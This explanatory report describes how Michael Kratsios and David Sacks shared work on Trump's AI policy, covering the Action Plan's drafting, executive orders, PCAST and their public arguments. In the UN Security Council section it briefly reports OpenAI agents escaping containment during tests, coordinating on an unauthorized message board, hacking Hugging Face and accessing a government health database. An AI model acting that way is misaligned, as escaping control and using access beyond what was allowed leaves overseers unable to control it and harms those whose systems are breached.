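# Michael Kratsios and David Sacks: how they divided the work on Trump's AI policy

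## The two offices and their powers

Michael Kratsios and David Sacks are two of the main figures behind President Trump's second-term policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and coordinates federal agencies but does not regulate companies. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto from January 2025 to March 2026. Trump created that post for him, and it was soon informally called "AI czar". Trump repeatedly gave the two men joint work. The AI Action Plan, the White House strategy of 23 July 2025, lists them as authors with Marco Rubio, then secretary of state and acting national security adviser. Kratsios and Sacks also co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside advisers.

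Kratsios heads a permanent office with a staff, and the Senate confirmed him. Sacks worked part-time, did not go through Senate confirmation, and remained a partner at his investment firm.

### A standing office and a personal appointment

Congress created OSTP in 1976, so the office continues from one president to the next, and its director needs Senate confirmation. Kratsios became Trump's science adviser, a job that requires no Senate vote, on inauguration day. The Senate confirmed him as director on 25 March 2025, by 74 to 25. Republicans held 53 seats, so at least 21 senators from outside the party voted for him.

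The director of OSTP works mostly through other agencies. He draws up national plans, coordinates departments' programs, advises on research budgets and represents the administration abroad. When the president signs an executive order (a written instruction to federal agencies, which cannot create or repeal a statute), OSTP often has to turn it into a plan. But Kratsios cannot fine a developer, license a model or stop a shipment of chips. The Commerce Department runs export controls, the rules on which technologies may go to which countries, and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. Only Congress can override state AI laws by statute.

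Kratsios already knew OSTP well from Trump's first term. He had been chief of staff to the investor Peter Thiel and a principal at Thiel Capital before joining the administration in March 2017 as deputy chief technology officer. For a time he was the only political appointee at OSTP and in effect ran it. The Senate confirmed him as chief technology officer by unanimous consent in 2019, and in 2020 he also became the Pentagon's acting head of research and engineering. After Trump left office, Kratsios became managing director and head of strategy at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models and sells to the Defense Department.

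Sacks had no comparable record in government. Like Kratsios, he came from Thiel's circle, having worked with Thiel at PayPal as chief operating officer. He then became a technology investor and in 2017 co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. He also co-hosted *All-In*, a popular podcast on business and politics, and in June 2024 he held a fundraiser at his San Francisco home that raised about $12 million for Trump's campaign. His influence in the White House depended on keeping the standing he already had with Trump and with the technology industry.

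Sacks was a special government employee, a temporary appointee who may work up to 130 days in a 12-month period, paid or unpaid, and may keep outside business interests under ethics rules. The limit is about half of a normal working year. It applies to days worked, not to the length of the appointment, as Bose explained for Reuters, so Sacks could hold the post for 14 months by spreading out his days. In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats wrote to him to ask whether he had already exceeded the limit.

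The formal location of Sacks's post is a little unclear. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) and *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council*, a notice from the American Educational Research Association, both place it inside OSTP, the office that Kratsios directs. Even if they are right, that does not mean Sacks answered to Kratsios in practice. Trump chose Sacks personally, Sacks had direct access to the president, and Trump's executive orders address the special advisor and the science adviser separately.

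### Sacks's investments and the ethics waivers

A federal criminal statute bars executive branch employees, including temporary ones, from taking part in government matters that would affect their own financial interests. An official with such an interest can stay out of the matter, sell the asset or obtain a written waiver. Sacks sold assets and also received waivers, which required the official responsible for his appointment to find that his remaining interests were too small to be likely to affect the integrity of his work.

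Sacks and Craft Ventures had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings by March 2025, at least $85 million of it his own, according to an ethics memo described in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). They had owned Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana directly. Sacks kept interests in crypto start-ups. The White House gave him a waiver for crypto policy in March and another for AI policy later that year.

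AI was the harder case, because it is difficult to define an AI investment. Venture capitalists hold stakes in many private companies, most of them hard to sell quickly, and by 2025 many software start-ups were selling some kind of AI product. On 30 November 2025, The New York Times reported from Sacks's filings that he had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The filings classed 438 of the technology investments as software or hardware, although the companies advertised AI services or had AI in their names. The Times also found that the filings gave neither the value of his remaining stakes nor the dates on which he had sold the others, so outsiders could not tell whether he had profited from his government role.

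Sacks called the article a "nothing burger", and his lawyers sent the paper a letter disputing its account. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules for special government employees, that the Office of Government Ethics had determined which types of AI company he should sell and which he could keep, and that government service had cost him money.

The figure of 449 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts a small stake in a minor company with a chatbot the same as a large stake in a firm whose business depends on federal AI policy. The missing values are a more serious problem. A waiver rests on a judgment that the interest is small, and the White House made that judgment about its own adviser without publishing enough for anyone else to check it. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile from a watchdog group hostile to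 the administration, goes further and accuses Sacks of steering policy "to the benefit of industry". His supporters in the industry had wanted lighter regulation from the start and saw his background as a qualification.

Kratsios has faced less criticism over conflicts of interest. As a Senate-confirmed nominee, he had to file a public financial disclosure and sign an ethics agreement before the vote, and he cannot keep a second job at an investment firm. Critics of his industry ties object that he moved from Thiel's firm into government, then to a Pentagon AI contractor, and then back into government with authority over AI strategy. Some scientists objected that he was the first nominee for the post without a doctorate. Others dislike his policies. *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* (Donovan, 2026) disputes several claims Kratsios made in an October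 interview, including that science is slowing down and that the private sector should play a bigger part in science.

### The council they chair together

PCAST is the one body in which the two men hold the same rank. Trump re-established it in January 2025 through Executive Order 14177, which made both men co-chairs, but he appointed no members for the next 14 months. PCAST makes recommendations to the president and has no power to carry them out.

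The White House named the first 13 PCAST members on 25 March 2026. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) found that almost all were current or former chief executives of large technology companies. The list includes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Michael Dell of Dell Technologies, Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. It also includes the investor Marc Andreessen; Fred Ehrsam, a co-founder of the crypto exchange Coinbase; and David Friedberg, who hosts *All-In* with Sacks. Jacob DeWitte runs a nuclear fission company, and Bob Mumgaard runs a fusion company. The physicist John Martinis is the only university scientist.

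Earlier councils had a quite different makeup. By Taylor's count, eight of the 15 people who served in Trump's first term were university scientists and only two were chief executives; the other five led research or technology at their companies. The January 2025 order, as quoted by AERA, calls for members with "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation". The council can have up to 24 members, and the White House promised more appointments, so the balance could still shift. As first appointed, the council gave the heads of Nvidia and AMD a formal way to advise a government that decides where their companies may sell chips.

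The co-chairs described its purpose somewhat differently. Kratsios spoke of American leadership and what new technologies would mean for "the American worker", while Sacks spoke of winning in AI and other advanced technologies.

### Who held the work after March 2026

Sacks gave up the czar post on 26 March 2026, a day after the White House published the PCAST list, but kept his advisory post as the council's co-chair. He told Bloomberg that he had "used up" his days, as quoted in DL News' *President Trump’s crypto czar is stepping down*, and that as co-chair he could advise on technologies besides AI. He also promised to keep working on the AI legislative framework that the White House had released the week before. Some coverage treated the council seat as a promotion, and Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* dated the order that established PCAST to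 that week, though the order was 14 months old.

The 130-day rule only partly explains Sacks's departure. It limits how many days a special government employee can work in a year but does not bar reappointment in a later year. Bose noted that earlier that month Sacks had publicly called for the United States to get out of the Iran war, a rare break with the administration, but did not report any connection between this and his departure.

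Sriram Krishnan, Sacks's closest colleague, followed him within months. Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen's venture firm, had been the senior White House policy adviser on AI, and in June he was preparing to leave by the end of the month. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* called Sacks and Krishnan "key architects" of the AI agenda and reported who was taking over. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy in the White House, was continuing their work. He had helped them lobby Congress and push for preemption, in which federal law overrides state AI laws. Much of the influence over AI policy had moved to the Cabinet, especially to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had just imposed export controls on the AI developer Anthropic, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

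Kratsios does not appear in that account. His absence is weak evidence about his influence in general, since a single dispute over Anthropic's models dominated the month. It does fit the limits of his office, because the dispute involved powers that Commerce had and OSTP lacked.

For much of 2026, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, coordinated the agencies involved in AI policy. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* described her as the "undisputed AI wrangler" over eight months. Axios had reported in June that she was not typically involved in day-to-day AI policy. Both accounts could be true if she decided who handled what and others worked out the substance. Wiles was still chief of staff in early October and left some time after that.

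By then Trump had a new AI czar. Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and former US attorney in Manhattan, took office as director of national intelligence on 3 August 2026, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). On 4 October Trump put him in charge of a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", after the president's preferred name for AI. Unlike Sacks, Clayton works for the government full-time, heads an agency, and was confirmed by the Senate, although only for the intelligence post.

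Reports differ on who leads the task force. According to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton leads it and reports to Trump and Wiles, and the other members include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names Clayton and Ferguson as joint leaders and lists the vice president, the secretaries of defense and the Treasury, and Sacks as members. The group has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibilities. Neither article names Kratsios as a member, but neither presents its list as complete.

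Sacks had a place in the new structure six months after leaving the old one. He had stayed close to the administration in the meantime. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still introduced him as Trump's "top" adviser on AI, and Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, called the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley "remarkably durable". As of December 2026, he remains co-chair of PCAST and an outside adviser to the president, with no department or staff to direct.

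Clayton's duties have kept growing. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that in late November he was also due to take temporary charge of that office while Kirsten Davies, the nominee for national cyber director, awaited Senate confirmation. Kratsios is still director of OSTP in December, as he was in March 2025, and holds the other PCAST chair. He attended a UN Security Council meeting on AI in September as OSTP director.

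## Who wrote the Action Plan and the executive orders

Dean Ball, a policy adviser on Kratsios's staff at OSTP, says he wrote most of the AI Action Plan. The plan lists Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio as its authors. Trump had assigned the job to the three posts they held. Ball left the government in August 2025 and gave several long interviews about the work. Those interviews are the best evidence of who did what, though they are one man's account of his own project.

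It is harder to tell who drafted the executive orders. Their texts list the officials who must carry them out, but those officials may not have written them.

### From the January order to the July release

Trump commissioned the plan on 23 January 2025 in an executive order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He gave the job to the assistant to the president for science and technology (Kratsios), the special advisor for AI and crypto (Sacks) and the national security adviser (Mike Waltz, then Rubio from May), with a deadline of 180 days.

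The order gave Kratsios slightly more to do than Sacks. Kratsios and the national security adviser, but not Sacks, could choose which agencies to bring into the work on the plan. All three had to review what agencies had done under President Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump had already revoked, and identify measures that hindered the new policy. Where an agency could not drop such a measure at once, Kratsios was to help arrange exemptions. He was also to work with the White House budget office on rewriting two Biden-era memos about how agencies use and buy AI. These differences probably follow from OSTP's ordinary job of coordinating agencies.

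OSTP was given the lead on "day two or three" of the administration, Ball said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. He mentioned this while praising Kratsios as savvy, but did not say whether Kratsios had asked for the assignment. Ball did not witness it himself, since he joined OSTP only in mid-April, according to MeriTalk.

The office began in February by asking the public for ideas through a formal request for information, and it received a little over 10,000 comments. Ball read many of them and found a small share extremely useful, especially some detailed proposals on power for data centers. Groups representing dairy farmers also commented. Ball wanted a section on agriculture but dropped it because he did not have enough proposals he felt sure of.

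Kratsios himself had recruited Ball, who was then a think-tank researcher with a newsletter on AI policy, known for criticizing SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. After the 2024 election, Ball published his recommendations for the next administration, and some of the people joining it got in touch. Ball said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan* that Kratsios offered him a job while still awaiting Senate confirmation. The paperwork then took months. Congress gives OSTP a tiny budget, so many of its staff formally belong to other agencies, universities or nonprofits. Ball guessed that the office had 25 or 30 people when he left, and had heard that it had about 150 under Biden.

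Ball said in an interview with two law scholars that the first draft was complete by the end of April or early May (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball 2025, *Navigating AI Policy*). That was two or three weeks after he arrived, and he said it went quickly partly because he had done most of the research before he joined. He may also have inherited material from the colleagues who ran the public consultation, but he did not discuss what they had written. He worked at OSTP for about 14 of the 26 weeks between the order and the release, so when he said that he "held the pen" for the vast majority of the process, he probably meant the drafting and review rather than the whole six months.

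The staff member who keeps the master text of a policy has real power, because agencies' comments sometimes conflict and that person decides between them. Ball increased that power by dividing up the review. Normally, every agency with a stake in a policy joins the discussion and comments on shared drafts. Ball sent each agency only the objectives that concerned it, with the explanatory paragraph and list of actions under each. An agency involved in one action saw the whole list for that objective, and the Commerce Department, which was involved in most of the plan, saw nearly all of it. Ball compared the result to 20 or even 40 separate reviews running in parallel. He also used AI models to simulate agencies' objections and prepare for them.

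He did this because a complete draft was more likely to leak if many people had it, and because he expected that officials commenting on matters outside their field would kill good ideas. The drawback is that few people outside the White House could judge the strategy as a whole. Agencies received the full text only at the last minute, and even then Ball asked them to approve only their own parts. White House offices got all of it about a month before release.

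The plan still changed during the review. Ball estimated that the late-April draft was about 75% similar to the published version. He spent the following months asking agencies whether each action was specific enough, whether it was the right way to reach the goal, and whether they had the staff and money for it. He found this much harder than writing the first draft. In late May, Rubio reorganized the National Security Council, and much of its technology work passed to OSTP. Ball said that anything "vaguely AI-related" then came to him by default.

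The White House published the plan on 23 July, 181 days after Trump's order.

### What Kratsios, Sacks and Krishnan contributed

Kratsios's part is the clearest of the three. He hired Ball, the main drafter, and told him the job would center on the plan, and his office controlled the text. Ball designed the drafting process and checked it with people above him, who presumably included Kratsios. None of this shows that Kratsios wrote particular passages. As far as Ball described it, Kratsios acted as a manager and gave him a lot of room.

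Sacks's role is much less clear. In his interviews with Statecraft and with Frazier and Rozenshtein, Ball did not describe anything that Sacks wrote, added or struck out. This is weak evidence that Sacks did little, because Ball said he could not repeat what colleagues had said in internal discussions, which would include Sacks's comments. Sacks also had about a month to read the full text, and as one of the three officials responsible for it he was well placed to insist on changes. Ball stressed that White House staff have to stay within positions that the president's senior aides have agreed on. Sacks may have shaped the plan mostly by helping to settle those positions.

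News coverage gives Sacks's colleague Krishnan more credit than those two interviews do. The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* credited him with a central role in the plan. Sacks called him a key partner in it, including on policy initiatives and international diplomacy, according to News Times' *Trump AI policy adviser Krishnan is giving up White House role* (2026). Neither article specifies what he did. Sacks was also praising a departing friend, and "key partner" could mean that Krishnan drafted the plan, negotiated over it or promoted it abroad.

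MeriTalk described Krishnan as a senior policy adviser for AI at OSTP, which would make him a colleague of Ball's in Kratsios's office. So even if OSTP wrote the whole plan, Sacks's allies may have helped write it.

Ball has described the authorship differently on different occasions. *America's AI Action Plan*, a short post he published on Hyperdimensional the day the plan was released, names Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio as the authors and thanks officials across the government. After leaving, he told Statecraft "I wrote the plan", and he told The Cognitive Revolution that he was not its single author but had a lot of creative control. These accounts are broadly consistent if the official names show who is responsible for the document. Rubio's name is good evidence for that reading. He became national security adviser at about the time Ball finished the first draft, and he is listed as an author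 because the January order had given the job to whoever held that post.

Critics of the plan focused more on the officials named on it than on who drafted it. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Tech Policy Press that the administration had brought the tech industry "right into the heart of the White House". She pointed to Sacks's career in venture capital and Kratsios's at Scale AI. She also wrongly listed the budget director, Russell Vought, as an author, though the January order did require the authors to coordinate with him. Ball's account weakens her argument a little, since the main drafter came from a think tank. But Sacks and Kratsios had to approve what he wrote, and officials can shape a text a great deal by deciding what they will sign off on.

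### What the plan contains

The plan groups more than 90 policy actions under three "pillars" (Wilson Sonsini, *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*, 2025). Each pillar contains about a dozen objectives. Ball sees the objectives as the country's AI strategy and the actions under them as a to-do list that agencies can start on with their existing budgets and legal powers.

The first pillar is about innovation, and Ball mostly emphasized getting people to use AI. OSTP's main task under this pillar is to ask the public which federal rules get in the way. Ball was thinking mainly of older rules that assume a human will do the work, rather than rules about AI. Some laws, for example, require a person to inspect a construction site, which can rule out continuous monitoring by drones. The plan also supports automated laboratories, for which the National Science Foundation had announced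 a $100 million program, and a Defense Department proving ground for autonomous vehicles and drones. Other actions address fake images and recordings as evidence in court.

The second pillar, on infrastructure, calls for faster permits for data centers, more skilled workers to build them, and high-security data centers for the military and the intelligence agencies. It covers the electrical grid only in general terms. Ball regretted this and said the ideas were not ready in time.

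The third pillar covers diplomacy and security. The administration wants allies to buy American AI and wants better enforcement of export controls on chips. One action is for intelligence agencies to share more with the Commerce Department about who is breaking the rules. Another is to explore ways to verify a chip's location, so that officials could notice if a buyer passed it on to another country. Ball said he did not know whether this was technically feasible or whether it would create a security weakness. The plan leaves open which chips China may buy, a question that later divided the administration's supporters.

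Ball explained that if an agency does not carry out its part of the plan, OSTP finds out why and tries to resolve the problem with the agency. If that fails, OSTP calls the White House chief of staff. The plan asks the intelligence agencies to track the abilities of leading Chinese AI labs, and Ball expected the work with them to be among the hardest. He left less than three weeks after the release, partly because he thought he was the wrong person to oversee this stage. He considered himself a good writer of plans but only a decent manager. Kratsios therefore lost his main drafter just as the job became getting agencies to act, and a small office needs support from people close to the president to do that.

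### The orders of 2025, and who drafted them

Unlike the plan, an executive order binds federal agencies. Trump issued his main AI orders of 2025 by the end of July, except for a December order on state laws. The orders issued by July gave Kratsios and Sacks the following work.

| Date (2025) | Subject | Post named | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January | AI Action Plan | Kratsios's and Sacks's | Write the plan with the national security adviser; review measures taken under Biden's AI order |
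| 23 April | AI education | Kratsios's and Sacks's | Kratsios chairs a task force; Sacks is a member |
| 23 July | Ideological neutrality in federal AI | Kratsios's | Advise the budget office on guidance for agencies that buy language models |
| 23 July | Data center permitting | Kratsios's | Work with Commerce on funding for qualifying projects |
| 23 July | AI exports | Kratsios's | Advise Commerce on setting up the program and choosing proposals; appoint an official to the group that coordinates financing |

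The April order, the White House's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (2025), shows the usual arrangement when both men had a part. Kratsios chaired the order's task force and could invite other agencies to join. Sacks was a member, alongside four Cabinet secretaries, and had no separate duty. The task force had 90 days to plan a national AI competition for students and teachers, and it was also to find companies and universities to help produce teaching materials for schools.

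*Watt's Next?* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that Commerce was to make funding for data centers available, with OSTP's involvement. Commerce also leads on exports, and the budget office leads on neutrality. So OSTP appears in all three July orders but leads none of them.

In November, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up research by training AI on federal scientific data and using the national laboratories' supercomputers. The Energy Department runs it, while Kratsios, as the president's science adviser, provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. His role is close to OSTP's traditional work. The program also continues a theme of the Action Plan, since Ball saw science as an area where the federal government has unusual leverage.

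The table does not show who wrote each document. An order has to assign work to someone who can do it, and a director with a staff and a budget is a more natural choice than a part-time adviser. Sacks's absence from the orders on neutrality and exports therefore reveals little about his influence on them, and Kratsios's presence does not prove that he drafted them. Ball said that OSTP ran the agency reviews for the orders released with the plan, but he also said that an order could reach him as a draft that somebody in the White House had started after once thinking the idea was good. His job was then to circulate the draft and work out what it should become.

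The best example is the neutrality order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It begins with a sharp attack on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs and on what it calls transgenderism. Its rules are fairly narrow and apply only to language models that agencies buy. The models must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and a vendor can meet the neutrality rule by disclosing how it has instructed and evaluated its model. Alan Rozenshtein, one of Ball's interviewers, told him that the order seemed to have two authors writing for two audiences. Ball replied that this was true "in some ways" but that the discussions had been nuanced throughout, and he again declined to repeat what others had said. He defended the order as an attempt to make companies more open about the values they build into models. Rozenshtein may well be right about the two authors,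 but Ball did not hint at who they were.

### The AI export program

The export order shows that OSTP can take part in a program while having little control over it. The order's stated aim, in the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), is to spread American AI abroad and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Ball defended this approach on practical grounds, telling The Cognitive Revolution that global standards spread when countries adopt technology they find useful, not when governments write standards in a room and persuade other countries to sign up.

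The program therefore promotes complete packages, which the administration calls the American AI stack. Each package has to include:

- chips, servers, data storage, cloud services and networking, with a description of how much of this companies make in the United States
- systems for preparing and labeling data
- AI models
- security measures for the models
- applications for a particular use, such as health care or farming

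Suppose that a chipmaker, a cloud company and an AI developer form a consortium to sell a service to hospitals in another country. In their proposal to the Commerce Department, they have to name the target country, explain who will build, own and operate the data centers, and list the federal help they want. They also have to comply with export controls, so they cannot use the program to get around limits on chip sales. The commerce secretary consults the State, Defense and Energy departments and OSTP, then decides whether to make the proposal a "priority AI export package".

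A package with that status gets priority access to federal financing. The order cites laws governing three agencies that already support American business abroad. The Export-Import Bank could lend the foreign buyer money for American equipment, or guarantee a private loan. The International Development Finance Corporation could invest in the data center and insure it against political risks such as expropriation. The Trade and Development Agency could pay for a feasibility study. A group chaired by the secretary of state coordinates this support, and Kratsios may appoint a senior OSTP official to it.

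This could matter most in countries where private lenders consider a large data center too risky. But the order gives federal lenders no new money, so an AI package may compete with other projects for the same funds. The order also depends on rival companies agreeing to bid together. A buyer might prefer to choose its own chips, cloud provider and model, and the order does not explain why a complete package would be better.

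Commerce had until 21 October 2025 to set up the program. Companies would then have up to 90 days to respond to its call for proposals. Kratsios can advise on which proposals to accept, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decides, and the State Department is in charge of the overall export strategy.

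## What each man argued, and to whom

Kratsios and Sacks agree on most of the big questions about AI. Both believe the United States is in a race with China, that the Biden administration regulated out of fear, and that heavy rules protect large companies from small ones. But they took these views to different audiences and stress different dangers. Kratsios mostly worries that caution will stop people from using AI, while Sacks worries more about who will control it and spends much more of his time attacking named opponents.

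### Kratsios on fear and regulation

A week after the Action Plan came out, Kratsios gave one of his fullest public accounts of his views at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He said of the Biden administration that "fear was what led almost all of their policy decisions" (CSIS transcript, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025). He called the administration "manically obsessed" with existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. In his view, this obsession produced Biden's 2023 AI order, which he described as an assault on the industry.

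That description is exaggerated. The order required developers who trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report their safety tests to the government, but they did not need permission to release it. Kratsios has a better case when he calls such limits arbitrary, because the amount of computing used is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

He told CSIS that it was "critically important" to test whether models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. He explained that biologists have to question a model by hand to find out, and that the national laboratories employ people who can do this. But he objected to letting such risks drive the whole strategy. The Action Plan covers them in one of its roughly 90 items.

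Kratsios wants each regulator to handle AI in its own field. The Food and Drug Administration would judge AI for medical diagnosis, and the Transportation Department would judge self-driving cars, much as it already dealt with electronics in cars. He contrasted this with the European Union's AI Act, which applies one set of rules across the economy and which he considers out of date. The main weakness of his approach is that the most capable models are general-purpose. A chatbot that helps a user design a pathogen is not a medical device or a vehicle, and it may not fall under any existing regulator until after the harm is done.

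His argument about China comes from Trump's first term, when he tried to persuade other governments to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. He told CSIS that many refused because the United States could not offer them a complete package with financing. He thinks the stakes are higher with AI because governments will feed tax and health records into the models that run their public services, and he said it would be "a really, really big problem" if an adversary supplied those models. He concludes that the United States should make its technology as easy to buy as possible, which is the reasoning behind the export program.

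### Kratsios on international bodies

On 24 September 2025 Kratsios took this case to the UN Security Council, in a debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He spoke right after China's executive vice foreign minister, who wanted the UN to play "a central role" in governing AI. Kratsios replied that the United States "totally" rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. He argued that too much regulation concentrates power and makes governments more likely to use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He also listed "so-called existential risk" among "ideological fixations", along with social equity and "climate catastrophism".

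This was harsher than what he had told CSIS two months earlier. The two statements are compatible if he was talking about weapons at CSIS and a loss of human control at the UN, but he did not draw that distinction in either place.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who chairs the International AI Safety Report, had already made the opposite case at the same meeting. He said that AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years if current trends continued, and that scientists did not know how to build systems that reliably follow instructions and avoid harming people. He argued that governments should therefore plan for a loss of control even if the probability is small. He also said that no country can deal with the problem alone, and called for technology to verify that countries keep their agreements, as inspectors do for nuclear weapons. Kratsios thanked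 Bengio for the briefing but did not answer these points.

The speech got a mixed reception. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised its "respectful but firm tone" and its message that the UN would not dictate American policy. The Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, heard a change of tone from the United States. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* linked the speech to the administration's doubts about the large-scale risks that other countries had repeatedly raised. Axios (2025) pointed out that if AI causes a disaster, the United States may be outside any global agreement on how to respond.

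Kratsios repeated the rejection on 20 February 2026 at a summit in New Delhi, where leaders were about to issue a joint statement on AI, according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). The full speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), is the best statement of his case to foreign governments. He compared AI to nuclear power, which in his view could have brought abundance if countries had not abandoned it out of fear. He said a focus on speculative risks "entrenches incumbents" and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. But he accepted that some rules are necessary, because people will not use a technology they do not trust.

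He also defined sovereignty for his audience. He argued that no country can build everything from chips to applications by itself, so a country that waits until it can will fall behind. In his view, a country should buy the best technology now, let its national companies build on it and keep control of its own data. "They build it; it's yours", he said of American firms and the data centers they would sell.

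A foreign minister could use Kratsios's point about Huawei against him, since a country that runs its public services on American AI depends on the United States. Local ownership and encryption would help protect that country's data but would do less to protect its supply of chips and models, because Washington decides which of them may leave the United States.

Kratsios returned to the Security Council on 23 September 2026 for its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. By then, those risks had become much harder to call hypothetical. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) described how, in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents had escaped containment during tests, organized themselves on an unauthorized message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI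 models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", as quoted in Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI said that decisions about AI could not be left to laboratories in San Francisco and would require international cooperation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that badly managed AI could endanger humanity. So the heads of two leading American AI companies were asking for more government involvement than the US government wanted.

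Kratsios warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This is slightly softer than his 2025 position, since it allows for dialogue. The administration had also accepted some international cooperation in practice, including a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation lists among that week's developments. Still, China again called for shared governance while the United States rejected international controls, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) argued that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" put him at odds even with Xi Jinping.

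### Kratsios on science

Kratsios makes a separate argument to scientists. At the National Academy of Sciences in May 2025, he said that research budgets had grown for decades while progress had slowed, and that spending money well mattered more than increasing budgets. He wants companies and philanthropists to do more of the work, and he sees AI as a way to get more discoveries from each researcher and each dollar. The Genesis Mission puts this idea into practice.

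Critics dispute both Kratsios's claim that science is slowing down and his plan to speed it up with AI. Donovan denies that there is a slowdown. The administration's budget proposal that same spring would have cut National Science Foundation funding by more than half. AI models for science learn from experimental data, much of it from publicly funded laboratories, so cuts on that scale could hold back the AI-driven research Kratsios is counting on.

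### Sacks on runaway AI and government control

Sacks argued against the pessimists in a long post on X in August 2025, titled "A Best Case Scenario for AI?". He attacked forecasts of a rapid takeoff, in which one company's model repeatedly improves itself until the company has a superintelligence and is far ahead of everyone else. He wrote that the leading models instead had similar scores on benchmarks, companies kept overtaking each other, and models still needed people to give them instructions and check their work. He considered this close to ideal, because competition keeps any one company from gaining too much power.

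The post was decent evidence that nobody had pulled far ahead by the summer of 2025, but much weaker evidence that the forecasts had failed. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of this kind, placed the takeoff in 2027. Many safety researchers also think that humans could lose control of AI even if no company races ahead, and that close competition raises the risk by leaving less time for testing. The OpenAI agents that broke out in July 2026, though not a superintelligence, acted together without authorization, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's view that models wait for instructions.

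Sacks has not changed his mind much. "I think this is becoming a panic", he told CBS News in September 2026, and said that developers were responsible for making their technology safe.

On a podcast of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz in October 2025, Sacks said that the AI catastrophe he feared looked more like George Orwell's *1984* than *The Terminator*. He argued that as people come to get most of their information through AI, whoever sets the models' values could distort the news, rewrite history and watch what everyone asks. In his view, governments have the strongest motive to do this, and safety rules could give them the means. Critics of "woke AI" often cite Google's Gemini, whose image generator in 2024 depicted America's founders as people of several races. The error was embarrassing rather than dangerous, but it showed that a company's instructions to a model can override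 historical fact.

Safety researchers share part of this worry. The first risk Bengio described to the Security Council in 2025 was that AI could concentrate economic, political or military power in a few hands. Bengio thinks governments need more visibility and control over the companies to prevent this, while Sacks expects the danger to come from that control. Trump's order on ideological neutrality makes Sacks's position harder to defend, because it has federal agencies decide which models are neutral enough to buy. Sacks's supporters can fairly say that a customer may choose what it buys, but the federal government is such a large customer that its choices could influence what companies build.

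### Sacks against Anthropic

Sacks's best-known dispute began in October 2025, after Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. In the essay, Clark compared advanced AI to a mysterious creature and said that it was right to be afraid. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and he blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups. Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. A safety law can favor large companies if it requires lawyers and testing that small rivals cannot afford.

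Amodei answered a week later in a statement on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership. He wrote that the company had praised much of the Action Plan and worked with the Defense Department, and that it preferred a national standard to a mix of state laws. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that it therefore had no reason to harm them. California's SB 53, the AI safety law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its most demanding rules.

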